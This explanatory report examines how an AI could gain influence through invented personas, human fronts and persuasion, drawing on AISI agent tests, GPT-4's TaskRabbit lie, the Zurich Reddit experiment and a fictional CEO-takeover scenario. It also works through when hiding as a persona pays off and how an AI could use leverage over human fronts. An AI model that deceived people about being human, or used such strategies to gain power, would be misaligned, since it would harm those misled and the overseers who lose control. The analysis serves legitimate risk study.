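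Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI attributes the behaviour mainly to the agent's persistence with a hard task. In some runs, faulty instructions had made the task seem impossible by permitted means, but agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. AISI does not know how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained line of activity, so 10 runs in 122 is not a reliable rate for other settings.

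The case shows that a current system can invent people for its own purposes, and that a site with millions of users may not stop it. It also shows that passing as a person can achieve very little. The maintainer had to decide whether the code was safe, and more supporters did not make it safer. But the episode lasted at most four days, so the invented people had done almost nothing to earn trust. A persona with two years of useful contributions might have been harder to refuse. AISI says the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance.

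In the same paper, one agent left instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. An account's history could therefore look like one person's but be the work of several agents.

### Privacy and exclusion

Stricter checks would make such inventions harder, but they would also affect everyone else, including whistle-blowers, dissidents and people with stigmatised illnesses, who have good reasons to hide their names. Digital rights groups warn that the EU wallet's safeguards are not ready and that it could make Europeans easier to track, according to Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026). World ID has met stronger resistance. Biometric Update's *World ID makes case for enterprise-scale authentication, but some aren’t buying it* reports that authorities in countries including Spain, Brazil, Kenya and South Korea have banned it or taken enforcement action.

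Defenders reply that a well-designed check reveals less about a person than the checks people already accept. Someone who proves her age with a photo of her driving licence also reveals her name and address, whereas an EU wallet can confirm only that she is over 18. Adler and colleagues add that if deception overwhelms the internet and no private method exists, institutions may turn to systems that link everything a person does online to their legal identity. Several of the paper's lead authors worked at OpenAI and Microsoft, whose products contribute to the problem, but that doesn't affect whether the argument is sound.

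The risk of excluding people is harder to address. Some people have no identity documents or suitable phone, and a person banned by mistake could not start again under a new name. An issuer could also refuse credentials to people it disliked. Adler and colleagues suggest having several issuers so that no single one decides who counts as a person, but people could then collect credentials from each issuer and open more accounts.

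EU law makes the digital identity wallet voluntary and protects people who choose not to use one. A bank or website must therefore offer them another way to get access, which an AI could also try to use. The check would reliably exclude AI only if it also excluded people without a wallet.

### Identifiers for AI agents

Some developers instead accept that AI agents will use the internet and want each agent to be traceable to someone. Adler and colleagues compare this to the system that lets a browser confirm which website it has reached.

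In October 2026 World announced World ID for Agents, which lets financial firms check that a verified person delegated a task to an AI agent. A firm could then limit how many agents one person sends, or block all of that person's agents after a fraud. The first partners included the investment firms Bain Capital and VanEck, but *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) lists no bank among them. Proof that some person is behind an agent also doesn't give a victim the name of someone to sue, unless the firm already knows its customer.

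People need a way to trace AI agents to their operators. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, describes a 2026 case in which an AI agent published an attack on a developer who had rejected its code. The agent's account stayed active and no operator came forward. An identifier would have helped only if the site hosting the account had required one, and even a valid identifier might lead to someone who no longer controlled the agent.

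An AI that acts openly could benefit from an identifier that it can't drop after betraying someone. People would have less reason to suspect that it had cheated before under another name, and its good record would count for more. World's identifier ties the agent to a person, so much of that trust would go to the person. To earn trust of its own, the AI would need an identifier tied to the model itself.

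## Judging whether a leader needs a face, a body or human deputies

Human leaders inspect troops, sit through meetings and shake hands, while an AI with a stable identifier and a long record would still be only a name on a screen. Three well-known cases suggest that people will follow a leader they never see. Satoshi Nakamoto, the Taliban leader Mullah Omar and the anonymous author of the QAnon posts all kept a following without appearing in public. Omar's lasted through the two years between his death and its announcement.

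### Satoshi Nakamoto

In October 2008, someone using the name Satoshi Nakamoto posted the design for Bitcoin, a digital currency that works without a bank, to a mailing list for cryptographers. Readers didn't need to know who Nakamoto was, because any programmer could check the design and, from January 2009, the code.

Nakamoto could publish new versions of the software but could not make anyone install them. Nakamoto came closest to giving a command in August 2010, after a flaw let someone create about 184 billion bitcoins in a currency meant never to exceed 21 million. Nakamoto released a corrected version within hours and asked users to switch to it. Enough users switched that the false coins disappeared from the shared record. They had their own reason to comply, because the flaw threatened the coins they already held.

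Nakamoto stopped posting in December 2010 and left the work to programmers who used their real names, including Gavin Andresen. The name alone could not settle later arguments. During a 2015 dispute over how many transactions Bitcoin should handle, a message from one of Nakamoto's old email addresses opposed one side's plan. Many readers doubted it was genuine, and in 2017 part of the community split off with its own currency. A founder who never appears also leaves others to decide who may use the name. In 2016 Andresen endorsed the computer scientist Craig Wright's claim to be Nakamoto, but later called trusting Wright a mistake. The High Court in London ruled in 2024 that Wright was not Nakamoto.

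### Mullah Omar

Omar led people who were fighting a war, so his case is a harder test. Dawn reported that the Taliban issued statements in his name until July 2015 and later admitted that he had died on 23 April 2013. They said they had wanted to keep his death secret until foreign forces stopped fighting them, according to The National's *Taliban say leader’s death covered up to wait out Nato drawdown*.

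Omar had acquired his authority in person. In April 1996 religious scholars from across Afghanistan gathered in Kandahar and named him "commander of the faithful" before a large crowd, as he wore a cloak that many believe belonged to the Prophet Muhammad. In *From Mullah Omar to Mansur*, the analyst Ruttig (2015) recalls a three-hour meeting with him in 2000 and describes him as long-winded and without charisma. Omar's standing came from his title, which he kept after he vanished in 2001.

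The later messages mostly gave approval and left the detail to others. In July 2015, for example, an Eid message called peace talks legitimate. The Lowy Institute notes that this smoothed over an argument between the Taliban's office in Qatar and its leaders in Pakistan. Field commanders already ran their own fronts with little interference. Ruttig argues that this freedom kept them content while their shared allegiance to Omar held the movement together.

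Omar's deputy, Mullah Akhtar Mansur, and his supporters apparently wrote most of the statements. According to Gulf Times, the Taliban's website also carried a biography describing Omar as still active, to quell rumours of his death. Some insiders were suspicious. According to Dawn, one member of the governing council told reporters he doubted the Eid message because Omar had not attended a big gathering or sent an audio message for years.

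When the truth came out, Mansur took over as leader, but rivals backed Omar's 26-year-old son and complained that Mansur had been chosen only by his own group. Ruttig thought using Omar as a figurehead had made Mansur and other leaders look like tricksters to many Taliban. He wrote within days of the announcement, so his account of who drafted the statements is provisional.

### The author of the QAnon posts

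In October 2017 an anonymous user of the message board 4chan began posting as "Q" and claimed access to American government secrets. The posts described a hidden war between President Trump and a ring of powerful child abusers. One of the first predicted that Hillary Clinton would be arrested within days. She was not arrested, but by December 2020 Q had published nearly 5,000 posts and had followers in many countries.

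Q seldom asked for anything difficult. In most posts, Q set riddles or told readers to do their own research and trust "the plan". In June 2020 Q asked followers to take an oath as "digital soldiers", and many filmed themselves doing it. Some followers committed serious crimes that Q had not ordered in any post. In 2018 an armed follower blocked a bridge near the Hoover Dam with an armoured truck and demanded the release of a government report. Q had not posted for four weeks when believers joined the crowd that stormed the US Capitol in January 2021.

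The boards displayed a code calculated from each poster's password, so readers could tell when two posts came from someone with the same password, but not who that person was. When the code changed, the people running the board vouched for the new one. Other supporters explained the riddles in videos under their own names, and some built large audiences.

Q faced impostors, rival interpreters and a long list of failed predictions. In 2022 two teams of language analysts concluded that two men had probably written Q's posts. One had been among Q's first promoters, and the other had helped run the board that Q later used. If the analysts were right, Q had also been among the followers under another name. Both men denied writing the posts.

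### People on the spot, or few orders to give

These cases suggest a pattern. Unseen leaders either work through people who are present or lead groups that need few orders.

| Leader | What the leader mostly asked for | Who was present | What followers could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Satoshi Nakamoto** | That people install software | Programmers, some of whom used their real names | The code |
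| **Mullah Omar** | Loyalty, and acceptance of his deputies' decisions | Deputies and field commanders | Almost nothing after 2001 |
| **Q** | Belief, and help in spreading it | The board's administrators and the video-makers | That posts came from the same password |

An unseen leader who gave strangers detailed orders every day, without deputies physically present, would count against the pattern. The operator of Silk Road, an online drug market that ran from 2011 to 2013, comes close. Under the name Dread Pirate Roberts, he paid a small staff to answer customers and settle disputes, and he directed them by chat. This worked because all the work was online and the pay arrived regularly. But leading this way may make it hard to know who the staff are. By the end, an undercover federal agent was using one employee's account, and the operator didn't notice. In 2015 a jury convicted Ross Ulbricht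 of running the site, though he received a presidential pardon in 2025.

So the pattern needs an exception for paid work that people can do entirely online. An AI could use that exception more easily than a human could, because it could do much of the online work itself and would need people mainly for the rest.

### The faceless leaders nobody remembers

Famous cases show that a leader can succeed without showing a face, but not how much showing one helps, because they leave out the people who failed. Before Q, other 4chan users had posed as government insiders under names such as FBIAnon, and few people outside the board remember them. Suppose that 3 out of 3,000 faceless would-be leaders won a lasting following, compared with 30 out of 3,000 visible ones. People could still point to three successful faceless leaders, even though visible ones succeeded ten times as often.

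Visible leaders also fail and are forgotten. David Chaum founded DigiCash under his own name, and it offered electronic money years before Bitcoin but went bankrupt in 1998. A fair comparison would need a list of attempts by both visible and anonymous leaders, including the failures.

Selection bias can also hide successful deceptions. Historians know about the Taliban's only because it came out. If a leader had died and his deputies had kept the secret for good, the record would show an ordinary leader who rarely travelled.

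Poor odds would discourage an AI less than a person, because it could try many personas at once at little cost.

### What appearing in person proves

Followers most need to see a leader in an emergency. During the 2016 coup attempt in Turkey, a video call was enough to show people that President Erdoğan was alive and free. A television presenter held her phone up to the studio camera so that viewers could see his face. An AI can already produce a face and a voice, so the Taliban council member's complaint about missing audio would be easier to answer today, but his complaint about gatherings would be harder. People who know that software can fake a video also have more reason to insist on meeting in person.

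An AI that led openly would not have to prove it was alive, but followers would have to know that an order came from the AI and not from its developer or an intruder. A cryptographic signature could show that someone holding a certain key had approved the message. But the people who ran the AI's computers might also hold the key, and followers would then be relying on them, much as Q's readers relied on the board's administrators.

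Nakamoto's route looks like the easiest for an AI to follow, because people could judge its work without trusting or meeting it. But people who installed Bitcoin were adopting a tool, and they dropped or changed it when they disagreed with its direction. An AI trying to get people to obey it in war or government would be closer to Omar's position, but without the ceremony in Kandahar that gave his name authority.

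### A hired worker in 2023

An AI that can't attend in person might send someone. The best-known early example comes from a test of OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release in 2023. The model persuaded a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to solve a puzzle designed to keep software out. When the worker asked whether the client was a robot, the model falsely claimed to have a vision impairment.

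*The TaskRabbit example*, the Alignment Research Center's own account of the test, explains that the evaluators let humans assist the GPT-4 agent when it got stuck for reasons that seemed fairly trivial, because they wanted to explore what might lie just beyond the abilities of current models. In a later critique, *How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4*, thinkingaides complains that most people know only sensational versions of the story. The test showed that a model could invent an excuse that a worker accepted, but not that GPT-4 could have hired and managed the worker alone.

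### A shop with an AI manager

By 2026 AI agents were hiring people for real jobs. In April, Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in real businesses, opened a shop in San Francisco run by an agent called Luna, which is based on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, supplied $100,000 and a debit card, and told Luna to make a profit, according to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026). SFist (2026) reports that they also helped with permits.

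Luna advertised for staff and interviewed them by phone, sometimes offering a job after a single call of five to 15 minutes. It did not always tell applicants that it was an AI unless they asked. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* quotes Luna's explanation that saying so in the advertisement would "likely deter good applicants". One worker accepted $24 an hour and two others $22, without health benefits. By the time reporters met them, the staff knew that their manager was an AI. The man earning $24 told The New York Times, in a report reprinted by The Star, that Luna checked in often and used a kind tone.

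The arrangement failed in ordinary ways. Luna mismanaged the staff schedule so badly that the shop closed for three days, and the business lost $13,000 in its first weeks. In June two doctors tried to buy something while Luna was offline, but the employee wasn't authorised to take their money. The doctors spent about two weeks arranging the purchase by email, and the mugs arrived broken.

In August the shop dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs asked it to look up the policy and reconsider the employee. People at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. A remaining employee told Pirate Wires (2026) that this was the easiest job he had ever had, with "a damn near non-entity" for a supervisor.

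Luna's memory failure, rather than its lack of a face, explains most of the lax discipline. A forgetful human manager who was physically present might have done no better, and Luna could watch the shop through security cameras. The staff also had little reason to fear Luna or depend on it, because Andon Labs formally employs them, guarantees their pay and says that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone.

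In *On Running a Real Business*, a post published under Andon Market's name, Luna claims to make dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and to refer strategic uncertainties to "the Board". That could describe many human managers. The people who signed the shop's lease and can end the experiment still have final authority. Andon Labs also runs a café in Stockholm in a similar way, where an AI agent screened applicants for a barista's job, interviewed them by phone and made offers, according to Fortune (2026).

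### Strangers for hire

The website RentAHuman, launched in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people for single tasks, such as collecting a package or photographing a shopfront. The News International's *Rent-a-Human lets AI agents hire people for real world tasks* reported that in its first days the site claimed more than 81,000 workers but only about 80 active agents, roughly a thousand people for each agent. RentAHuman later advertised more than 787,000 profiles, though people can create a profile without doing any work.

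Later that February, *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined 303 tasks on the site and found a median payment of $25 per worker. The site labelled 300 of the 303 posters as human, including those who had posted through software, so workers could not reliably tell who was employing them. Of the 37 tasks marked "completed", 35 showed no places filled.

A larger audit, *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026), suggests that most of the employers were still people. It covered 779 tasks advertised at the end of May, nearly all on RentAHuman. Labels attributed 676 of the listings to humans and 72 to agents or bots, which used only 20 displayed names. The labels don't show whether an AI acted on its own. About 31 per cent of all the listings required workers to prove their identity, even though they might not know who was employing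 them.

For a Wired article, the journalist Reece Rogers tried to find work on the site. He cut his rate from $20 an hour to $5 and received no offers. He applied for a $10 task, listening to a podcast and posting about it, and never heard back. An agent accepted him to deliver flowers to Anthropic's office for $110, but the job turned out to be a publicity stunt for an AI start-up, and he decided not to go. Wilkins reports in *Man Lets AI Rent His Body* that the agent sent him ten messages in a day and then wrote to his work email. Rogers earned nothing in two days, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*.

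The agent could do little once Rogers lost interest. A human client might not have managed much more, but she could have taken the flowers herself. The agent was also not a legal person, as JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) points out.

### When the front has plans of his own

An AI can replace a stranger who fails to deliver flowers. It would have much more trouble with a human front who holds an office, signs contracts or commands soldiers, because he could use those powers for himself.

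In 2010, Pakistan arrested Mullah Baradar, one of Omar's deputies in the Taliban, after he met representatives of the Afghan government without Pakistan's consent. Ruttig writes that the Taliban then removed him from his position, fearing that his captors would make him do their bidding. If police arrested an AI's front, his associates would likewise have reason to suspect that any later instructions he passed on came from the police, and the AI might have no other way to reach them.

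A front also gets the credit. Mansur led the Taliban's military campaigns for at least three years while statements went out in Omar's name, and by the time Omar's death became public, Mansur had enough standing of his own to claim the leadership. Unlike the dead Omar, an AI could object, perhaps by withholding its advice or publishing evidence of the arrangement, but exposure might ruin the AI along with its front. The longer the arrangement lasted, the more allies and reputation the front would have if he decided to carry on alone.

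Who gives way in such a partnership depends largely on who could manage without the other. Suppose the owner of a company earns £100,000 a year with an AI's advice, and could earn £95,000 with a rival system's advice or £60,000 with none. Breaking with the AI would cost her £5,000 a year, so she can refuse any demand that would cost her more. The AI would lose its only way of acting if she left, so it has to be careful about what it asks. If the rival systems disappeared, a break would cost her £40,000 a year, and the AI could demand far more.

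The AI could depend less on any one person by using several people as fronts, but each of them might expose it. If each had a 5 per cent chance of doing so in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of ten would expose it that year would be about 40 per cent. People who don't know whom they are working for can't reveal it, but people hired that way are usually strangers who hold no official position they could use on the AI's behalf.

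### The company head who rises on AI advice

A person who acts as a front for an AI may not know it. The AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes forecasts about AI, describes how this could happen in its fictional scenario *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*. The head of the leading AI company fears that the government will push him aside, and in 2027 he secretly has the company's systems made loyal to him. A later system writes his speeches, advises him on his appearance and favours stories about him on social media.

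An ally of his wins the 2028 presidential election and appoints him a special adviser. He gradually replaces the president's other advisers with his own loyalists, until he resembles a Japanese shogun, a military ruler who governed in the emperor's name. When China wants to agree on spheres of influence, its diplomats negotiate with him first, and the two presidents meet afterwards to shake hands.

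Members of AI Futures Project put the chance that a company head uses AI to become a dictator at between 2 and 20 per cent, assuming that AI systems do not themselves take over. These are guesses, and the scenario depends on strong assumptions: that one company has a commanding lead, that its systems end up with the goals their developers intended, and that nobody can confidently check what those goals are. The group accepts that the last two assumptions are in tension.

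If the AI were not loyal to the company head, it could use him while he was useful and then turn on him. AI Futures Project says this would look "basically identical from the outside". The president would be a front for the company head either way, but if the AI were disloyal, the company head would also be a front for the AI.

Weber's definition of power suggests that whoever gets their way when the company head and the system disagree is in charge. This test could mislead, because a system waiting for a better opportunity could give way on small matters, and one that controlled what he read might ensure that they rarely disagreed. Ordering the system to hand its work over to a rival's model would be a more revealing test. The company head can no longer do this in the scenario, because the government has shut down the rival American projects, partly at the company's urging. He wanted them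 gone, but like the owner whose alternatives disappeared, he now has no other system to use.

AI Futures Project hopes this uncertainty might deter people from trying. It would deter a cautious person content with his position more than someone like the man in the scenario, who acts because he expects to lose control if he waits.

The president might still have a chance of regaining power. The Tokugawa shoguns ruled Japan for more than 250 years while the emperors had little say, but in 1868 their opponents rallied around the emperor, whose formal authority gave them a lawful cause, and abolished the shogunate. A president still in office could offer the same to officials and soldiers who wanted to remove the company head. In the scenario, however, the AI has also left hidden flaws in the military's autonomous weapons, so even if the president won over the officers, they might be unable to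 control the weapons.

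## Estimating what disclosure or exposure does to trust and persuasion

An AI that works through a persona or a human front risks being found out. If it wanted people to accept an argument, it would lose ground if they returned to their old opinion on learning who had made the argument, whereas if it wanted them to confide in it, rely on it or follow it, it would lose ground if they stopped trusting it. Experiments have found quite different results for persuasion and for trust.

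People may learn that an AI was involved from a label at the start, from a later admission by the person using it, or from someone else exposing it. Most of the persuasion experiments tested labels, while the main trust experiments tested admissions, so how people found out could explain part of the difference in results.

### Debaters and canvassers against AI

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI against expert human persuaders in four experiments. The 6,923 participants exchanged text messages with a persuader without being told whether it was a human or an AI. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked for about 14 minutes and rated it again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

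| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| **Random members of the public** | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| **Best performers in a persuasion tournament** | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| **Elite debaters** | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| **The same debaters after coaching** | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| **Professional canvassers** | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place.

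The AI's main advantage was volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at a human pace, it did no better than the coached debaters. Participants rated this slower AI as more human, so seeming human does not explain why the faster one was persuasive. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate ones. Participants could barely tell which persuaders were giving them false information.

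In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. The canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by about 21 pence.

Most of the persuasive effect wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation. To gain lasting support, an AI would probably have to keep talking to people, who would then come to know it as a particular character.

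### The same words under different labels

Researchers can test whether a label weakens an argument by showing everyone the same text and changing only the stated author. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,601 Americans. Each participant read an AI-written message in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some read that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label.

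The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average. Messages with the AI label raised it by about 1 point less than those with the human label and 0.1 points more than those with no label, and neither difference was statistically significant. About 95 per cent of those who saw the AI label believed it, so disbelief doesn't explain the lack of a significant difference.

The experiment could still have missed a modest effect. Within the margin of error, the AI label could have reduced the shift by up to 2.9 points compared with the human label, nearly a third of the average shift. Older participants responded less well to the AI label than to the human one. The researchers also chose topics on which few people have firm views and ran the study in July 2024, when people had less experience of AI.

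In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo. Participants' belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent, and the drop lasted at least two months. Nieman Lab's *An AI chatbot helped Americans who believe in conspiracy theories* (2024) reports that the effect appeared even among people who strongly distrust AI.

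In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and Alonso then tested whether it mattered who people thought they were talking to. They told some of the 955 participants that their partner was an AI tool and others that it was a human expert. Belief in conspiracies fell in both groups, with no significant difference between them. The same method can also lead people into error, as Costello and others report in a later paper, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026).

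Some studies have found that labelling text as AI-written changes how people judge it. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments labelled as AI-written to be significantly less persuasive than identical ones labelled as human. In another study, people who learned that an AI had written some advice thought its source less competent but were just as willing to use the advice. Findings may conflict partly because researchers measured different things. A reader can call an argument weak and still be swayed by it, and Gallegos and colleagues note that ratings of a political message's quality don't reliably track its effect.

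### Admitting it and getting caught

Labels do more damage when people are judging someone who used AI. In all thirteen experiments that Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann ran for *The transparency dilemma* (2025), about professors, supervisors, analysts, investment funds and others, people trusted those who disclosed their use of AI less than those who did not. The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* reports that trust fell by 16, 18 and 20 per cent in different settings. Trust still fell when people softened the disclosure by saying that AI had only proofread the work or that a human had checked it.

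Exposure by a third party lowered trust further. Schilke told the university that such exposure was "the worst possible outcome as far as trust is concerned". This further loss of trust may have little to do with AI. *Softening the Blow* (Fennis and Stroebe, 2013) reports three experiments in which consumers reacted less harshly to a company's bad news when the company revealed it than when someone else did.

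*How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), a follow-up by Schilke and Reimann, traces the loss of trust to doubts about legitimacy. They use "legitimacy" more broadly than Weber does, to mean a sense that someone is behaving properly in their role. They give the example of a human resources manager who says she used ChatGPT to shortlist candidates. Her colleagues may think this is not how people normally hire, that she is avoiding her work, and that the choices don't reflect her own judgement.

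These doubts would apply directly to a person fronting for an AI, such as a mayor who admits that it makes her decisions. They apply less clearly to an AI acting under its own name, because nobody would accuse it of using a machine to avoid work. The penalty may also shrink as AI becomes ordinary at work, but Schilke and Reimann say this is still unclear (University of Arizona, *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less*).

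### Sympathy from a machine

The participants who talked about Save the Children rated the AI as more empathetic than the canvassers, without knowing which they had talked to. Other research suggests that the AI would lose this advantage if it were labelled as an AI. Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak reported in 2024 that people who described their troubles felt more heard when they received AI-written replies than human ones, but felt less heard once they learned that an AI had written the reply. In nine studies with more than 6,000 people, published by Matan Rubin and colleagues in 2025, participants rated AI-written replies as more empathetic when they thought a human had written them. Many preferred waiting a long time for a human's reply to getting an AI's immediately.

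*PeerPen* (2026) reports interviews about a tool that helps volunteers write to people in an online mental health community. One interviewee said she would take a comment less seriously if she knew AI had written it, and another called it "a violation of trust". These were a few people imagining their reactions, but Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins also found an "AI penalty" in a survey of 547 people. It applied to messages a person had written with AI help as well as to those AI had written alone.

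Labelling a message as AI-written might matter between friends and not in a debate. A widow who receives a letter of condolence already knows that her husband was kind. The letter comforts her partly because a friend sat down and thought about him, and the same words would comfort her less if no friend had. People do become attached to chatbots that they know are machines, so a label doesn't rule out closeness, but knowing from the start is different from finding out later that a supposed friend never existed.

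### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

The best-documented exposure of hidden AI personas took place on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members. People post an opinion for others to challenge and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their view. The forum's rules forbid undisclosed AI, but from November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI accounts to comment on 1,061 posts.

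*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's unreviewed summary, reports that between 9 and 18 per cent of the AI comments earned a delta, depending on the method, compared with 3 per cent of human ones. The comparison favours the AI because the software wrote 16 drafts of each comment and picked the best, while the human figure includes hasty replies. The team also discarded more than half the posts because of later deletions.

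According to the summary, no user ever raised the suspicion that AI had written the comments. But Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that Reddit said it had identified most of the accounts before the researchers came forward.

The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the members on 26 April. Their post, *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), lists some of the characters the AI had played: a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The moderators wrote that they would have refused permission if the researchers had asked.

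The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but defended the project's value and called its risks minimal. Reddit banned the accounts and prepared legal demands, according to 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*. The team decided not to publish. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the researcher Sarah Gilbert asks whether members will trust that they aren't talking to bots, and whether the forum can serve its purpose if they don't.

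Most of the anger was about the deception and the lack of consent, not the quality of the arguments. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), a later analysis of 1,532 of the comments, notes that the community's reaction centred on the false identities. Commenting on Retraction Watch's article, one reader asked why the author mattered if the words had changed someone's mind. Another wrote that if AI comments became common, nobody online would be able to persuade her any more.

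The case provides little evidence about whether exposure undoes persuasion. The team wrote its summary before the members knew about the AI, so the summary's figures can't show whether anyone who had awarded a delta went back to their old view.

### Arguments and standing

These findings are consistent if people respond to an argument mainly based on its content and to a relationship mainly based on who is in it. A woman who reads five reasons to pay student athletes has those reasons whoever wrote them. She may not have checked them, since Hackenburg and colleagues' participants were poor at spotting false claims. But if a party leader promises her a job, she depends on the leader to keep the promise, so it becomes worthless if the leader turns out not to exist.

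An AI that only wants to win an argument has little to gain from hiding that it is an AI, because it could argue openly and do about as well. It gains more from hiding when it needs standing, such as a reputation, a circle of friends or a place in an organisation, but exposure would also harm it most in those cases.

The evidence is weakest for long-term relationships, which matter most for power. Participants in the persuasion experiments didn't know their partners, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the AI's lead might not hold against persuaders whom people already know and trust. Researchers have not followed people through years of friendship with an AI they believed was human and then told them the truth. Some might feel betrayed, while others might decide the friendship was real enough to keep.

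Researchers have also tested arguments far more than commands. Someone who obeys in Weber's sense follows an order because it is an order, without weighing reasons, so who gives it should matter more than who makes an argument in a debate. This is a prediction, however, and an AI label might matter less if the order came through an office that people respected.

The effect of repeated scandals is also unclear. The Zurich team's accounts caused outrage partly because such cases were new. If they became common, people might stop caring, or they might stop trusting any stranger online, which would hurt honest newcomers as well as hidden AI systems.

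### A hidden persona over five years

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows when hiding would be worth the risk. Suppose a hidden persona brings an AI 100 units of influence a year, and the AI could have 60 a year under its own name. At the end of each year there is a 20 per cent chance that someone exposes the persona, after which the AI has no influence under any name.

The persona survives five years with probability 0.8⁵, or 0.33. Its expected influence over that time is

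100 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴) = 336

which is slightly better than the 300 the AI would get by being open. Over ten years, the hidden persona can expect 446 and the open AI gets 600.

| Yearly chance of exposure | Chance of lasting five years | Expected influence over five years (open AI: 300) | Expected influence over ten years (open AI: 600) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 452 | 803 |
| 10% | 59% | 410 | 651 |
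| 20% | 33% | 336 | 446 |
| 40% | 8% | 231 | 248 |

At 20 per cent, the five-year result is close enough for small changes to reverse it. Openness would be better if exposure also brought a one-off loss of more than about 54 units, perhaps because the AI's human allies deserted it, or if the open AI had more than about 67 units a year. Hiding is therefore better over five years only if admitting the truth would reduce the AI's influence by about a third or more. The falls in trust that the University of Arizona reports are smaller than that, though a trust rating is not the same as influence.

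The result depends even more on whether exposure is final. If nobody could trace the persona to the AI, the AI could operate openly after exposure and still collect 60 a year. Hiding first would then bring an expected 434 over five years, well above 300.

If ten personas each faced an independent 20 per cent yearly risk of exposure, the chance that at least one lasted five years would be 98 per cent, but exposures tend to happen together. The r/ChangeMyView moderators published the names of 13 accounts in a single post, so anyone who had dealt with one account could then look up the rest.

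### Disclosure duties in 2026

Disclosure laws can discourage hiding by penalising it. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires developers to design systems that talk to people so that users know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. Organisations that publish AI-written text to inform the public about matters of public interest must say that AI wrote it. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The article also requires developers to mark AI output so that software can detect it, which should raise the chance of exposure where the marks survive copying and editing.

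The United States has no general federal rule on AI disclosure, although members of Congress introduced two labelling bills in 2023. Some states have narrower laws. Since 2019, California has banned bots that mislead people about being artificial in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Since January 2026, it has also required companion chatbots to say that they are AI whenever a reasonable person might mistake them for a human.

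If Gallegos and colleagues are right, such labels will do little to make AI-written arguments less persuasive. They could still help people decide whom to rely on, and they would make it harder for a persona to gain standing by seeming human.

These duties, like any penalty on a developer, would not restrain an AI that had escaped its developer's control. They also let a human act as a front for an AI, because Article 50 doesn't require an organisation to label a text if a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A mayor who reviewed an AI's policy statement and took responsibility for it could therefore publish it as her own.
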